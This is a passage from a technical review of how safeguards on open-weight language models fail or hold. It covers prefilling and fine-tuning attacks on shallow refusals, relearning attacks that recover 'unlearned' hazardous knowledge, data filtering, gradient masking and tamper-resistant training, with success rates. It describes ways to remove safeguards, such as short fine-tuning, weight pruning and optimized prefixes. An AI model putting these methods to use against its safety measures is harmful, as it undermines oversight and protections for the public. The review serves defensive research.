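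An attacker who can write the start of the model's answer bypasses the opening-token probabilities that refusal training reduced. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, and in 2024 Anthropic also let customers do it with its Claude models. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% when they supplied forty.

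The same shallowness explains why fine-tuning attacks need so little training. The gradient is largest where the model gives the training text a low probability, which for a harmful answer is in the first few tokens. Fine-tuning therefore starts by undoing the behavior that produces refusals. In an attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

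### Deeper refusals

If refusals are weak because they are shallow, a developer could try training them to go deeper. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. The training reduced the success rate of attacks that supply forty tokens of a harmful answer from 57.0% to 4.5%, and that of an automated search for jailbreak text from 36.5% to 18.4%. But that kind of search is usually designed to make an agreeable opening more likely, which is the weakness this training addresses, and an attacker who knew about the training would target something else. The retrained model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, although the attack success rate was lower in several cases.

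The team's other fix, meant for companies that run a fine-tuning service, changes the training objective to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. After Llama-2 was fine-tuned this way on 100 harmful examples, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned harmless tasks about as well. This is good evidence for the explanation, since protecting five tokens blocked most of the damage. Like other defenses that rely on the provider running the training, it does not protect open-weight models.

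Later work has made refusals deeper still. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order in which DPO presents its examples. Averaged over three models, this raised a measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 of the answer from 3.3 to 9.0. It also made the models more resistant to attackers who supply the opening of the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that even far into a harmful answer, a model's activations carry a signal that it is harmful, which gets clearer as the answer goes on. The signal shows up mainly when someone inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So the model has information it could use to stop, but ordinary refusal training doesn't make it do so.

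Refusals have become harder to get past for people who can only change a model's input text, but fine-tuning still removes them. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) describes a way to jailbreak language models by fine-tuning them on ten harmless examples. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues also broke every open-weight model they attacked.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning began as a privacy measure, for people who wanted a company to remove their data from a trained model. Ideally, the resulting model would be indistinguishable from one that had never trained on the data. For dangerous knowledge, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that unlearning should also withstand deliberate attempts to extract the knowledge, unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, and small amounts of fine-tuning, but that existing methods often do not.

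Researchers need a way to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to build. The questions cover precursors to the most hazardous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge a weapon maker would need. Building a weapon also takes the ability to combine that knowledge, so a high score doesn't show that a model could help build one.

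The best-known unlearning method for this purpose is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), also from Li and colleagues. It uses a forget set of texts on hazardous topics and a retain set of ordinary texts, and trains the model to minimize

L = E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the activations at a chosen network layer for token t, and h₀(t) is the original model's activations there. The direction u is random but fixed before training, c sets how far to push, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text toward a single arbitrary point, while the second keeps the activations for ordinary text close to the original model's. After training, the later network layers receive much the same meaningless input for every hazardous question.

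Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. Unlearning reduced its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9% (guessing would give 25%). Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

RMU's loss pushes activations in a random direction and contains nothing that would erase a fact. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one that represents truthfulness, and the resulting models unlearned the hazardous material and did better on a test of truthful answers.

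Unlearning can also damage knowledge that the developer wants to keep. Li and colleagues tested a related method called CUT, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction instead of a random one. It preserved the model's knowledge of college biology but erased much of its knowledge of introductory virology. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that removing one entity, such as a person or a brand, can damage what a model knows about seemingly unrelated entities with overlapping internal representations. An attacker could exploit this by sending a company legitimate removal requests chosen to damage the model's knowledge of something else.

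### Ten unrelated examples

The first tests of unlearning were encouraging. Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations of a model that had undergone CUT, and the probes' answers were only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated jailbreak search on two hazardous questions, which broke the original model within 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. RMU's developers reported that it also resisted probes and this kind of search, but they found that fine-tuning on the forget set could bring the knowledge back.

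That left open whether fine-tuning had uncovered the old knowledge or taught it again. Łucki and colleagues therefore fine-tuned on texts that contained almost none of it. They assumed an attacker who can change the model's weights and activations. For comparison, they also trained a version of the same model with DPO to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics, and applied a second unlearning method, negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of hazardous answers.

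The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The model's answer is whichever of the four options it gives the highest probability, so refusal alone can't hide the model's knowledge.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
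| Adding optimized text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Editing activations as the model runs | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

A model can't learn enough hazardous material to double its score from ten texts that leave that material out, so RMU must have left most of the knowledge in the weights. Deleting 0.9% of the weights also brought much of it back, although deletion cannot add information.

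RMU was also easier to reverse than ordinary refusal training under every attack in the table. NPO resisted the attacks better, but it had lowered the MMLU score by 6 points before any attack, compared with 1 point for RMU. RMU beat refusal training on one test, in which the team tried to read answers from the activations of intermediate network layers. They got 31.8% from the RMU model and 48.2% from the one trained to refuse. An evaluation that relied on reading activations would therefore have made RMU look safer.

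The optimized text is a good example of an adaptive attack. RMU disrupts the model only after the model detects a hazardous topic. The standard search had failed against RMU, so Łucki and colleagues searched instead for text that prevents this detection. They optimized the text on six questions, and it worked across the benchmark.

### Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

Training on ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back, which shows that the model still had it. A failure would have been hard to interpret, because the model might have lost the knowledge or the examples might have been too remote from it to bring it back. Training on the forgotten facts themselves is a stronger attack, but it can also teach the model those facts again. Counting the training steps needed doesn't show whether the facts were hidden or missing, because nobody knows what number of steps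 would distinguish the two.

Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by using facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of historical events. Knowing the year of another event doesn't tell anyone whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They make the model unlearn all the facts, then split them at random into two sets, T and V. They retrain the model on T, as an attacker would, and measure its accuracy on V.

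If the unlearning removed the facts from the weights, training on T would restore the facts in T but not those in V, because T contains no information about V. If the unlearning only taught the model to withhold this kind of fact, training on T would reverse that habit, and the facts in V would come back too. The attack can be strong because it trains the model on the same kind of fact that it unlearned, but it can't reveal the answers to the test.

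In formal terms, let Y be the correct answer to one question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells someone about another. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. Accuracy on V gives an estimate of this. High accuracy means the weights must still hold the answers, while accuracy near chance suggests that they probably don't.

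Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, using historical dates, general-knowledge questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each attack retrained the model on 628 of the unlearned facts and tested it on 157 others. The recovery rate was the unlearned model's accuracy on those 157 facts divided by the original model's accuracy, after both were retrained in this way. When they tuned the unlearning to do little damage to other knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. On the historical dates, they also strengthened RMU until accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep fell to 25%, and the attack still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

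The design depends on T containing no information about V, so they checked this with randomly generated names and birth years. A model not previously trained on these birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V after training on T. They also built a model that would still store the facts it unlearned. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, which left the stored knowledge unchanged. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

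Two of the methods did much better, with recovery rates below 35%, on random birthdays the model had learned through ordinary fine-tuning. Knowledge added late may be more superficial and easier to remove. Many unlearning tests use made-up facts of this kind, so they probably overstate how well the methods remove what a model learned in pre-training.

If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, uncovering the facts in T might not help uncover those in V, and hidden knowledge would look removed in this test. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a skill such as writing code.

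### Patches since then

Later methods try to make unlearning survive relearning attacks, which are fine-tuning attacks meant to bring unlearned knowledge back. One of them uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss L, whereas SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change ε:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

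This method is adversarial training in which the attacker changes the weights instead of an input image. It makes the loss surface flatter around the final weights, so the first steps of a relearning attack should undo less of the unlearning.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the reason that unlearning is so easy to reverse. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and found the directions in which these vary most from token to token. A few of these dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor components share the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning reversed those changes most fully, often by more than 90%. Their simplified mathematical model of training predicts that, after T steps of relearning, the share of the change reversed along component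 k is about

1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that component and c is a constant. If relearning has reversed 95% of the change along one component, this formula gives only about 3% for a component with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues think this is because dominant components represent what related texts have in common, such as topic and grammar, so almost any related text pushes them back. Minor components represent what is particular to one text, and other texts don't push them in any consistent direction.

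Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on the minor ones. They combined it with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier method that filters common components out of each training update. They tested all of these with Deeb and Roger's split, retraining on T for 100 passes in the WMDP tests. MLP Breaking, in the table, is an unlearning loss that pushes the outputs of certain parts of the network away from their original directions.

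| Method | Cyber: before attack | Cyber: after attack | Biology: before attack | Biology: after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + SAM | 28.3% | 53.5% | 27.2% | 49.0% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
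| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The best combinations improve greatly on RMU and barely lower the MMLU score. Neither SAM nor MCU improves RMU alone by much, and most of the improvement comes from CIR together with MLP Breaking. Adding MCU to that pair gives the best result on biology, while adding SAM gives the best result on cybersecurity. These differences are uncertain because the held-out parts contain only about 40 cybersecurity questions and 30 biology questions.

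Xiao and colleagues also tried one adaptive attack, which trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. Accuracy with MCU reached only 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. On cybersecurity, however, the attack recovered less accuracy than plain retraining did, even though the attacker also had the original model. As with the image defenses, this suggests that the attack was weak. The scenario is also an odd one to plan for, since an attacker who has the original model doesn't need the unlearned one.

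The blind spot in Deeb and Roger's test also affects MCU's results. MCU is designed to make its changes in directions that differ from one text to the next, which is close to hiding each fact separately. A low score on V could therefore mean either that the knowledge is gone or that it remains but training on T no longer uncovers it. Someone would have to attack MCU in other ways to find out. Xiao and colleagues used models with 8 or 9 billion weights and left jailbreaks for future work.

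### What a guarantee could rest on

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed research up to mid-2026 and found no method that leaves a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data. They consider that standard necessary for hazardous knowledge, but it may be too strict for a hosted model. Deeb and Roger point out that safety may only require making the knowledge hard enough to reach, but they add that researchers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks.

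Li and colleagues designed unlearning with hosted models in mind. In a hosted model, suppressing knowledge can contribute to a guarantee like the one Clymer and colleagues describe, which is based on measurements of how long it takes to break the safeguards.

For open weights, a guarantee based on RMU or ordinary refusal training would have to assume that the attacker can't put together ten harmless examples and run a short fine-tuning job. Newer unlearning methods may support a guarantee against stronger attackers, but so far the evidence comes mostly from their own developers, in tests on small models with few kinds of attack.

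## Weights: knowledge kept out during training

Instead of dealing with dangerous material after pre-training, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it in the first place.

### Filtering the training data

The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model's weights is to remove it from the pre-training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with dual-use biology, knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons. They pre-trained several 6.9-billion-weight models, each on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

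The filter works in two stages so that it can process hundreds of millions of documents with little computing power. The first stage looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review and stayed in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier reads each flagged document and estimates whether it is about the unwanted subject or just mentions a pathogen in passing. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, or 8.4% of the pre-training documents.

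Filtering did not measurably harm the models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. To measure hazardous knowledge, the team first had to repair the WMDP biology questions, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right. In one repaired version, the model has to rate each of the four options without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

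The team then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by Circuit Breakers, the post-training defense used for comparison. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also broke Circuit Breakers quickly, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

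Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text along with the dangerous passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. When they blanked out the medical tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of only about 30. Both factors increased with model size. The token-filtered model did slightly worse in biology, the nearest subject, but not in other sciences. It also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model, probably because it only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text.

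Commercial developers filter their data too, but they publish little about it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. This reduced the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%. EleutherAI's blog post on the *Deep Ignorance* paper noted that no model provider had described its filtering methods. More than a year later, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection of individual harms for future training data.

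### Dangerous text that nobody labeled

The model trains on any dangerous text that a filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, expect this problem to get worse with scale, because the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes training on dangerous text but controlling which weights it can change. The developer adds units to the network, steers the gradients from text labeled dangerous into those units, and deletes them after training.

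What a model learns from unlabeled text tends to end up in the same units as what it learns from labeled text on the same subject. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one test, they confined what the model learned from a single token, "California", to one position in its activations. The tokens most closely tied to that position came to include Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the team had routed only "California" there. In their explanation, the labeled text first builds features in the dedicated units that are useful for the whole subject. Those features then help to predict unlabeled text on the subject, which reduces the error and therefore the gradient, so the rest of the network changes less.

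Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It sets aside a small group of dedicated weights and treats each text according to its label:

| Label | Weights used for prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | All | Dedicated weights only |
| Harmless | All except the dedicated weights | All except the dedicated weights |
| Uncertain | All | All |

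After training, the developer sets the dedicated weights to zero. The model can work without them because it was trained to do so on the harmless text.

To measure how well this works when some labels are missing, the team trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the dedicated weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabeled text had leaked into the remaining weights, whereas all of it would have leaked with a filter. Leakage also fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

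In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) argues that a model has no pressure to store dangerous knowledge twice if it can always use the weights dedicated to that knowledge. A commenter on the post called this the main crux. Shilov and colleagues' measurements support the claim for small models, since training on unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed the dedicated weights.

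They also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The labels cover whole articles, and an article labeled as medicine may contain plenty of biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They also applied RMU to a model trained on all the articles. Then they fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

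| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking withstood as much fine-tuning as the stricter filter and preserved more knowledge of the related subjects, but it made training on general knowledge about 5% to 6% less efficient.

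A larger test came in July 2026. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with up to 5 billion weights, giving each a separate removable module for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They measured what a model knew about a subject with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = s / S

The ratio is s/S, where S is the number of steps in an unfiltered model's training and s is the step at which that model predicted the subject as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 0.5 means that the tested model does as well as the unfiltered one did halfway through training. In models with 800 million weights, when half the data had no labels, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. With complete labels, the two methods did about equally well, and both removed more as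 the models grew.

That trend is less reassuring than it sounds. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, the larger models still knew more about the removed subjects than the smaller ones did. The unfiltered models had just improved faster. The fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. It is also unclear how well the method works when labeling errors follow a pattern, as a real classifier's errors probably would. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied it to its production models.

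*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method that isolates knowledge by its source. On four general benchmarks, its model scored about the same as a standard one.

### Copying only the outputs

Filtering and masking both require a developer to plan the removal before pre-training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a finished model. It uses distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher".

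The first experiment shows how little a model's outputs reveal about what its weights contain. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and a second one, the teacher, on English alone. Then they trained two students to imitate the teacher's outputs in both languages. One student was the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights. Both ended up with nearly the same outputs as the teacher. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the other learned it only about as fast as the teacher, which had not been trained on Korean. Imitating the teacher had suppressed the bilingual student's Korean without removing it from the weights.

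Developers rarely have a teacher model trained only on filtered data, because making one takes a complete training run. But a model behaves roughly like one after ordinary unlearning, so Lee and colleagues first make a model unlearn the subject, then train a new student on its outputs. The knowledge that remains in the unlearned model barely affects those outputs, so little of it reaches the student.

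Training a student from scratch is expensive. To save computing power, the student can start as a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

w_student = (1 − α) · w_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to overwrite. At α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the old model, including its hidden knowledge, and at α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. A higher α made the knowledge harder to relearn, but the student then needed more training to recover its other abilities. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as perfect filtering, used 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining, and required labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

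The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. With Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, the method made unlearning harder to reverse but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used for pre-training.

### What the attacker has to supply

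Deeb and Roger recovered unlearned facts by retraining a model on other facts. This method can't recover unrelated facts that the model never learned, so an attacker has to find text containing all of them and train the model on it until it learns them.

The training itself takes little compute or money. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and they concede that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same results as showing that up to 10,000 steps are enough to restore the lost knowledge. They estimate that a full run costs about $50 if the attacker already has the data.

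The data needed to restore the missing knowledge may be hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues, citing the cost of creating WMDP, suggest that a good dataset for an attack could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. Really dangerous material might be harder still to assemble, though they add that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects what a model learns from it. Someone who has gathered and understood all the material also needs the model less, but if the weights are open, that person can pass the retrained model on to people who do need it.

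Leaving data out of training protects very little when the data is freely available. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences and help biologists predict, for example, what a mutation will do. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights without viral proteins. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well as before on most tasks with other proteins, and the effect of filtering grew with model size. But most of the relevant sequences are public, and fine-tuning on them brought the largest model back to the unfiltered model's level for less than $80. Larger models cost more to restore, so the price could become an obstacle for models much bigger than these.

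### What absence cannot prevent

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract.

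An AI agent with a search tool can find texts that were kept out of its training data on its own. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could do the same search, so the model would give limited extra help. That is a good answer when the danger lies in a single fact, but it is less convincing for a capable model that can read a hundred papers and work out how to combine them.

Filtering also does little about tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. Earlier researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents, while a model can be toxic or compliant without any precise knowledge. *Safety pretraining* tries to instill good behavior from the start, but *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that a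 model trained this way remained brittle under tampering that involves no further training.

Some skills can be separated from closely related ones. Lee and colleagues removed multiplication and division from a small model while largely preserving addition and subtraction. Hacking is harder to separate, because finding a flaw in a program takes much of the same understanding as writing or repairing one. A developer can leave out texts about attacks but can't leave out programming without ruining the model as a coding assistant. Roland and colleagues trained a cybersecurity module on research papers. They tested only how well the model predicted such papers without the module, not whether it could still break into a computer. They accept that a clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily.

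Removing knowledge also takes it away from people with good uses for it, such as vaccine researchers. Filters make this worse by discarding harmless text. Shilov and colleagues note that O'Brien and colleagues' filter caught 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The provider of a hosted model can still make the knowledge available to trusted users. It could use Roland and colleagues' modules to switch virology on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else, and the four modules give 16 possible combinations from one training run. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the knowledge out of the model but giving trusted users a version connected to a restricted database. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same one, so the developer has to decide what knowledge to include for all of them.

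Finally, a capable model may infer what its developer left out of the training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. Textbooks and research papers could contain similar clues to knowledge that a filter has removed.

Maiwald and colleagues found only limited signs that protein models can make up for filtered data by learning from what remains. When they left out some families of viruses, the models got worse mainly at those families, and data on the other families did not make up for the loss. But fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on non-viral proteins, all of which the filter had allowed, closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins.

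## Gradients: making harmful fine-tuning fail

Someone who downloads a model controls all its further training, so a developer defending the gradient layer has to find weights from which harmful training fails. The developer wants the released weights to be a good general-purpose model, but wants any attack on them to produce a model that is either harmless or useless.

### Replacing harmful activations with noise

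Fine-tuning attacks need little training partly because a model's activations on harmful text already contain most of the information needed to produce it. RepNoise, introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024), tries to remove that information. Its training objective has three parts, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). One part makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, another preserves its performance on harmless tasks, and the third pushes the activations for harmful text toward random noise.

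The unlearning method RMU pushes hazardous activations toward one fixed point. RepNoise instead trains the model until a collection of its activations on harmful text looks like a set of random draws from a bell curve. If the two were indistinguishable, the activations would carry no information about the harmful text, and an attacker could not use a gradient computed from them to improve the model's harmful answers.

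### Training against a simulated attacker

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applies adversarial training to the weights. It begins with an ordinary safeguard that need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, this is an unlearning method similar to RMU. The main training then consists of an outer loop, in which the developer improves the model, and an inner loop, in which a simulated attacker fine-tunes it. Each pass through the outer loop works as follows:

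1. The program copies the current weights w and runs a simulated attack on the copy. In the experiments this took 64 steps of fine-tuning, on data drawn from several sources.
2. It measures how much hazardous ability the attacked copy has, using a tamper-resistance loss that is low when the attack has failed.
3. It computes the gradient of this loss at the attacked weights.
4. It computes a second gradient, which keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text accurate and its activations there close to their earlier values.
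5. It adds the two gradients, uses the sum to update the original weights w, and discards the copy.

In symbols, the training looks for weights that achieve

min over w of λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(w)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(w)

where E is the average over simulated attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and usefulness. An exact gradient would have to pass back through all 64 steps of the attack, which is very expensive. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it can apply the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original.

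An earlier method used a loss that made the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error spike in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They switched to a loss that rewards high entropy, which means that the attacked copy spreads its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens. With this loss, the model eventually resisted the attacker throughout the simulated attack.

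They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way for 750 outer steps and then attacked it with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows average accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing gives 25%, and on the parts of MMLU unrelated to the restricted subject.

| Subject | WMDP, no defense | WMDP, RMU after attacks | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | MMLU, no defense | MMLU, TAR |
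|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than RMU in these tests, but it lowered the model's score on unrelated knowledge by about 10.6 points. It helped less with refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

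### Making the attack backfire

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable. Self-destructing defenses allow harmful training but are designed to make it ruin the model's general abilities.

One of these, SEAM, works on the directions of two gradients. Let g_h be the gradient of the error on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the error on ordinary ones. A small harmful training step moves the weights by −η · g_h, which changes the error on ordinary answers by about

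−η · ‖g_h‖ · ‖g_b‖ · cos(g_h, g_b)

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. SEAM trains the model to bring the cosine toward −1, so that each step toward harmful answers is also a step away from useful ones. SEAM combines this with training on refusals and a term that raises the error on harmful answers (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*).

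Two other methods try to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and trains the model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token after that step. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests fluently but irrelevantly. An attacker has to undo this habit, and doing so is supposed to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

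### Four ways to write down an attacker

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sorted fifteen defenses by their intended effect on an attacker. Anchoring defenses, including RepNoise and TAR, are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. Self-destruction defenses are meant to make the model lose its capabilities as it learns that behavior. The training objectives follow four templates, each built on a standard alignment loss L_align, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles ordinary ones well.

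The robust-basin template protects the surroundings of the released weights:

max over δ in Δ of L_align(w + δ) + λ · L_c(w)

Here δ is a change to the model, Δ is the set of changes the developer allows for, and L_c is the error on ordinary tasks. The program looks for the worst change in Δ and trains the model to stay safe under it. Sharpness-aware minimization, which is also used in unlearning, is an example of this approach. Some versions perturb the activations instead of the weights.

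The information-removal template is the one RepNoise uses:

L_align(w) − β · L_h(w) + α · R_purge(w)

L_h is the error on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training increases it. R_purge is high when activations on harmful text still have useful structure, so reducing it turns those activations into noise.

TAR is an example of the look-ahead template:

L_align(w) + λ · R(w′), where w′ = SimAttack(w)

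The program simulates an attack that changes the model's weights from w to w′, and R penalizes whatever the developer does not want to be true of w′. The defense is anchoring if R penalizes harmful answers, and self-destruction if R penalizes remaining usefulness, as in CTRAP.

The coupling template does without a simulated attack:

L_align(w) + L_couple(w)

L_couple ties progress on harmful text to damage on ordinary text, as SEAM does with its opposed gradients.

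| Template | Anchoring | Self-destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | – |
| Information removal | RepNoise, KT-IPA (also look-ahead) | – |
| Look-ahead | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody | CTRAP |
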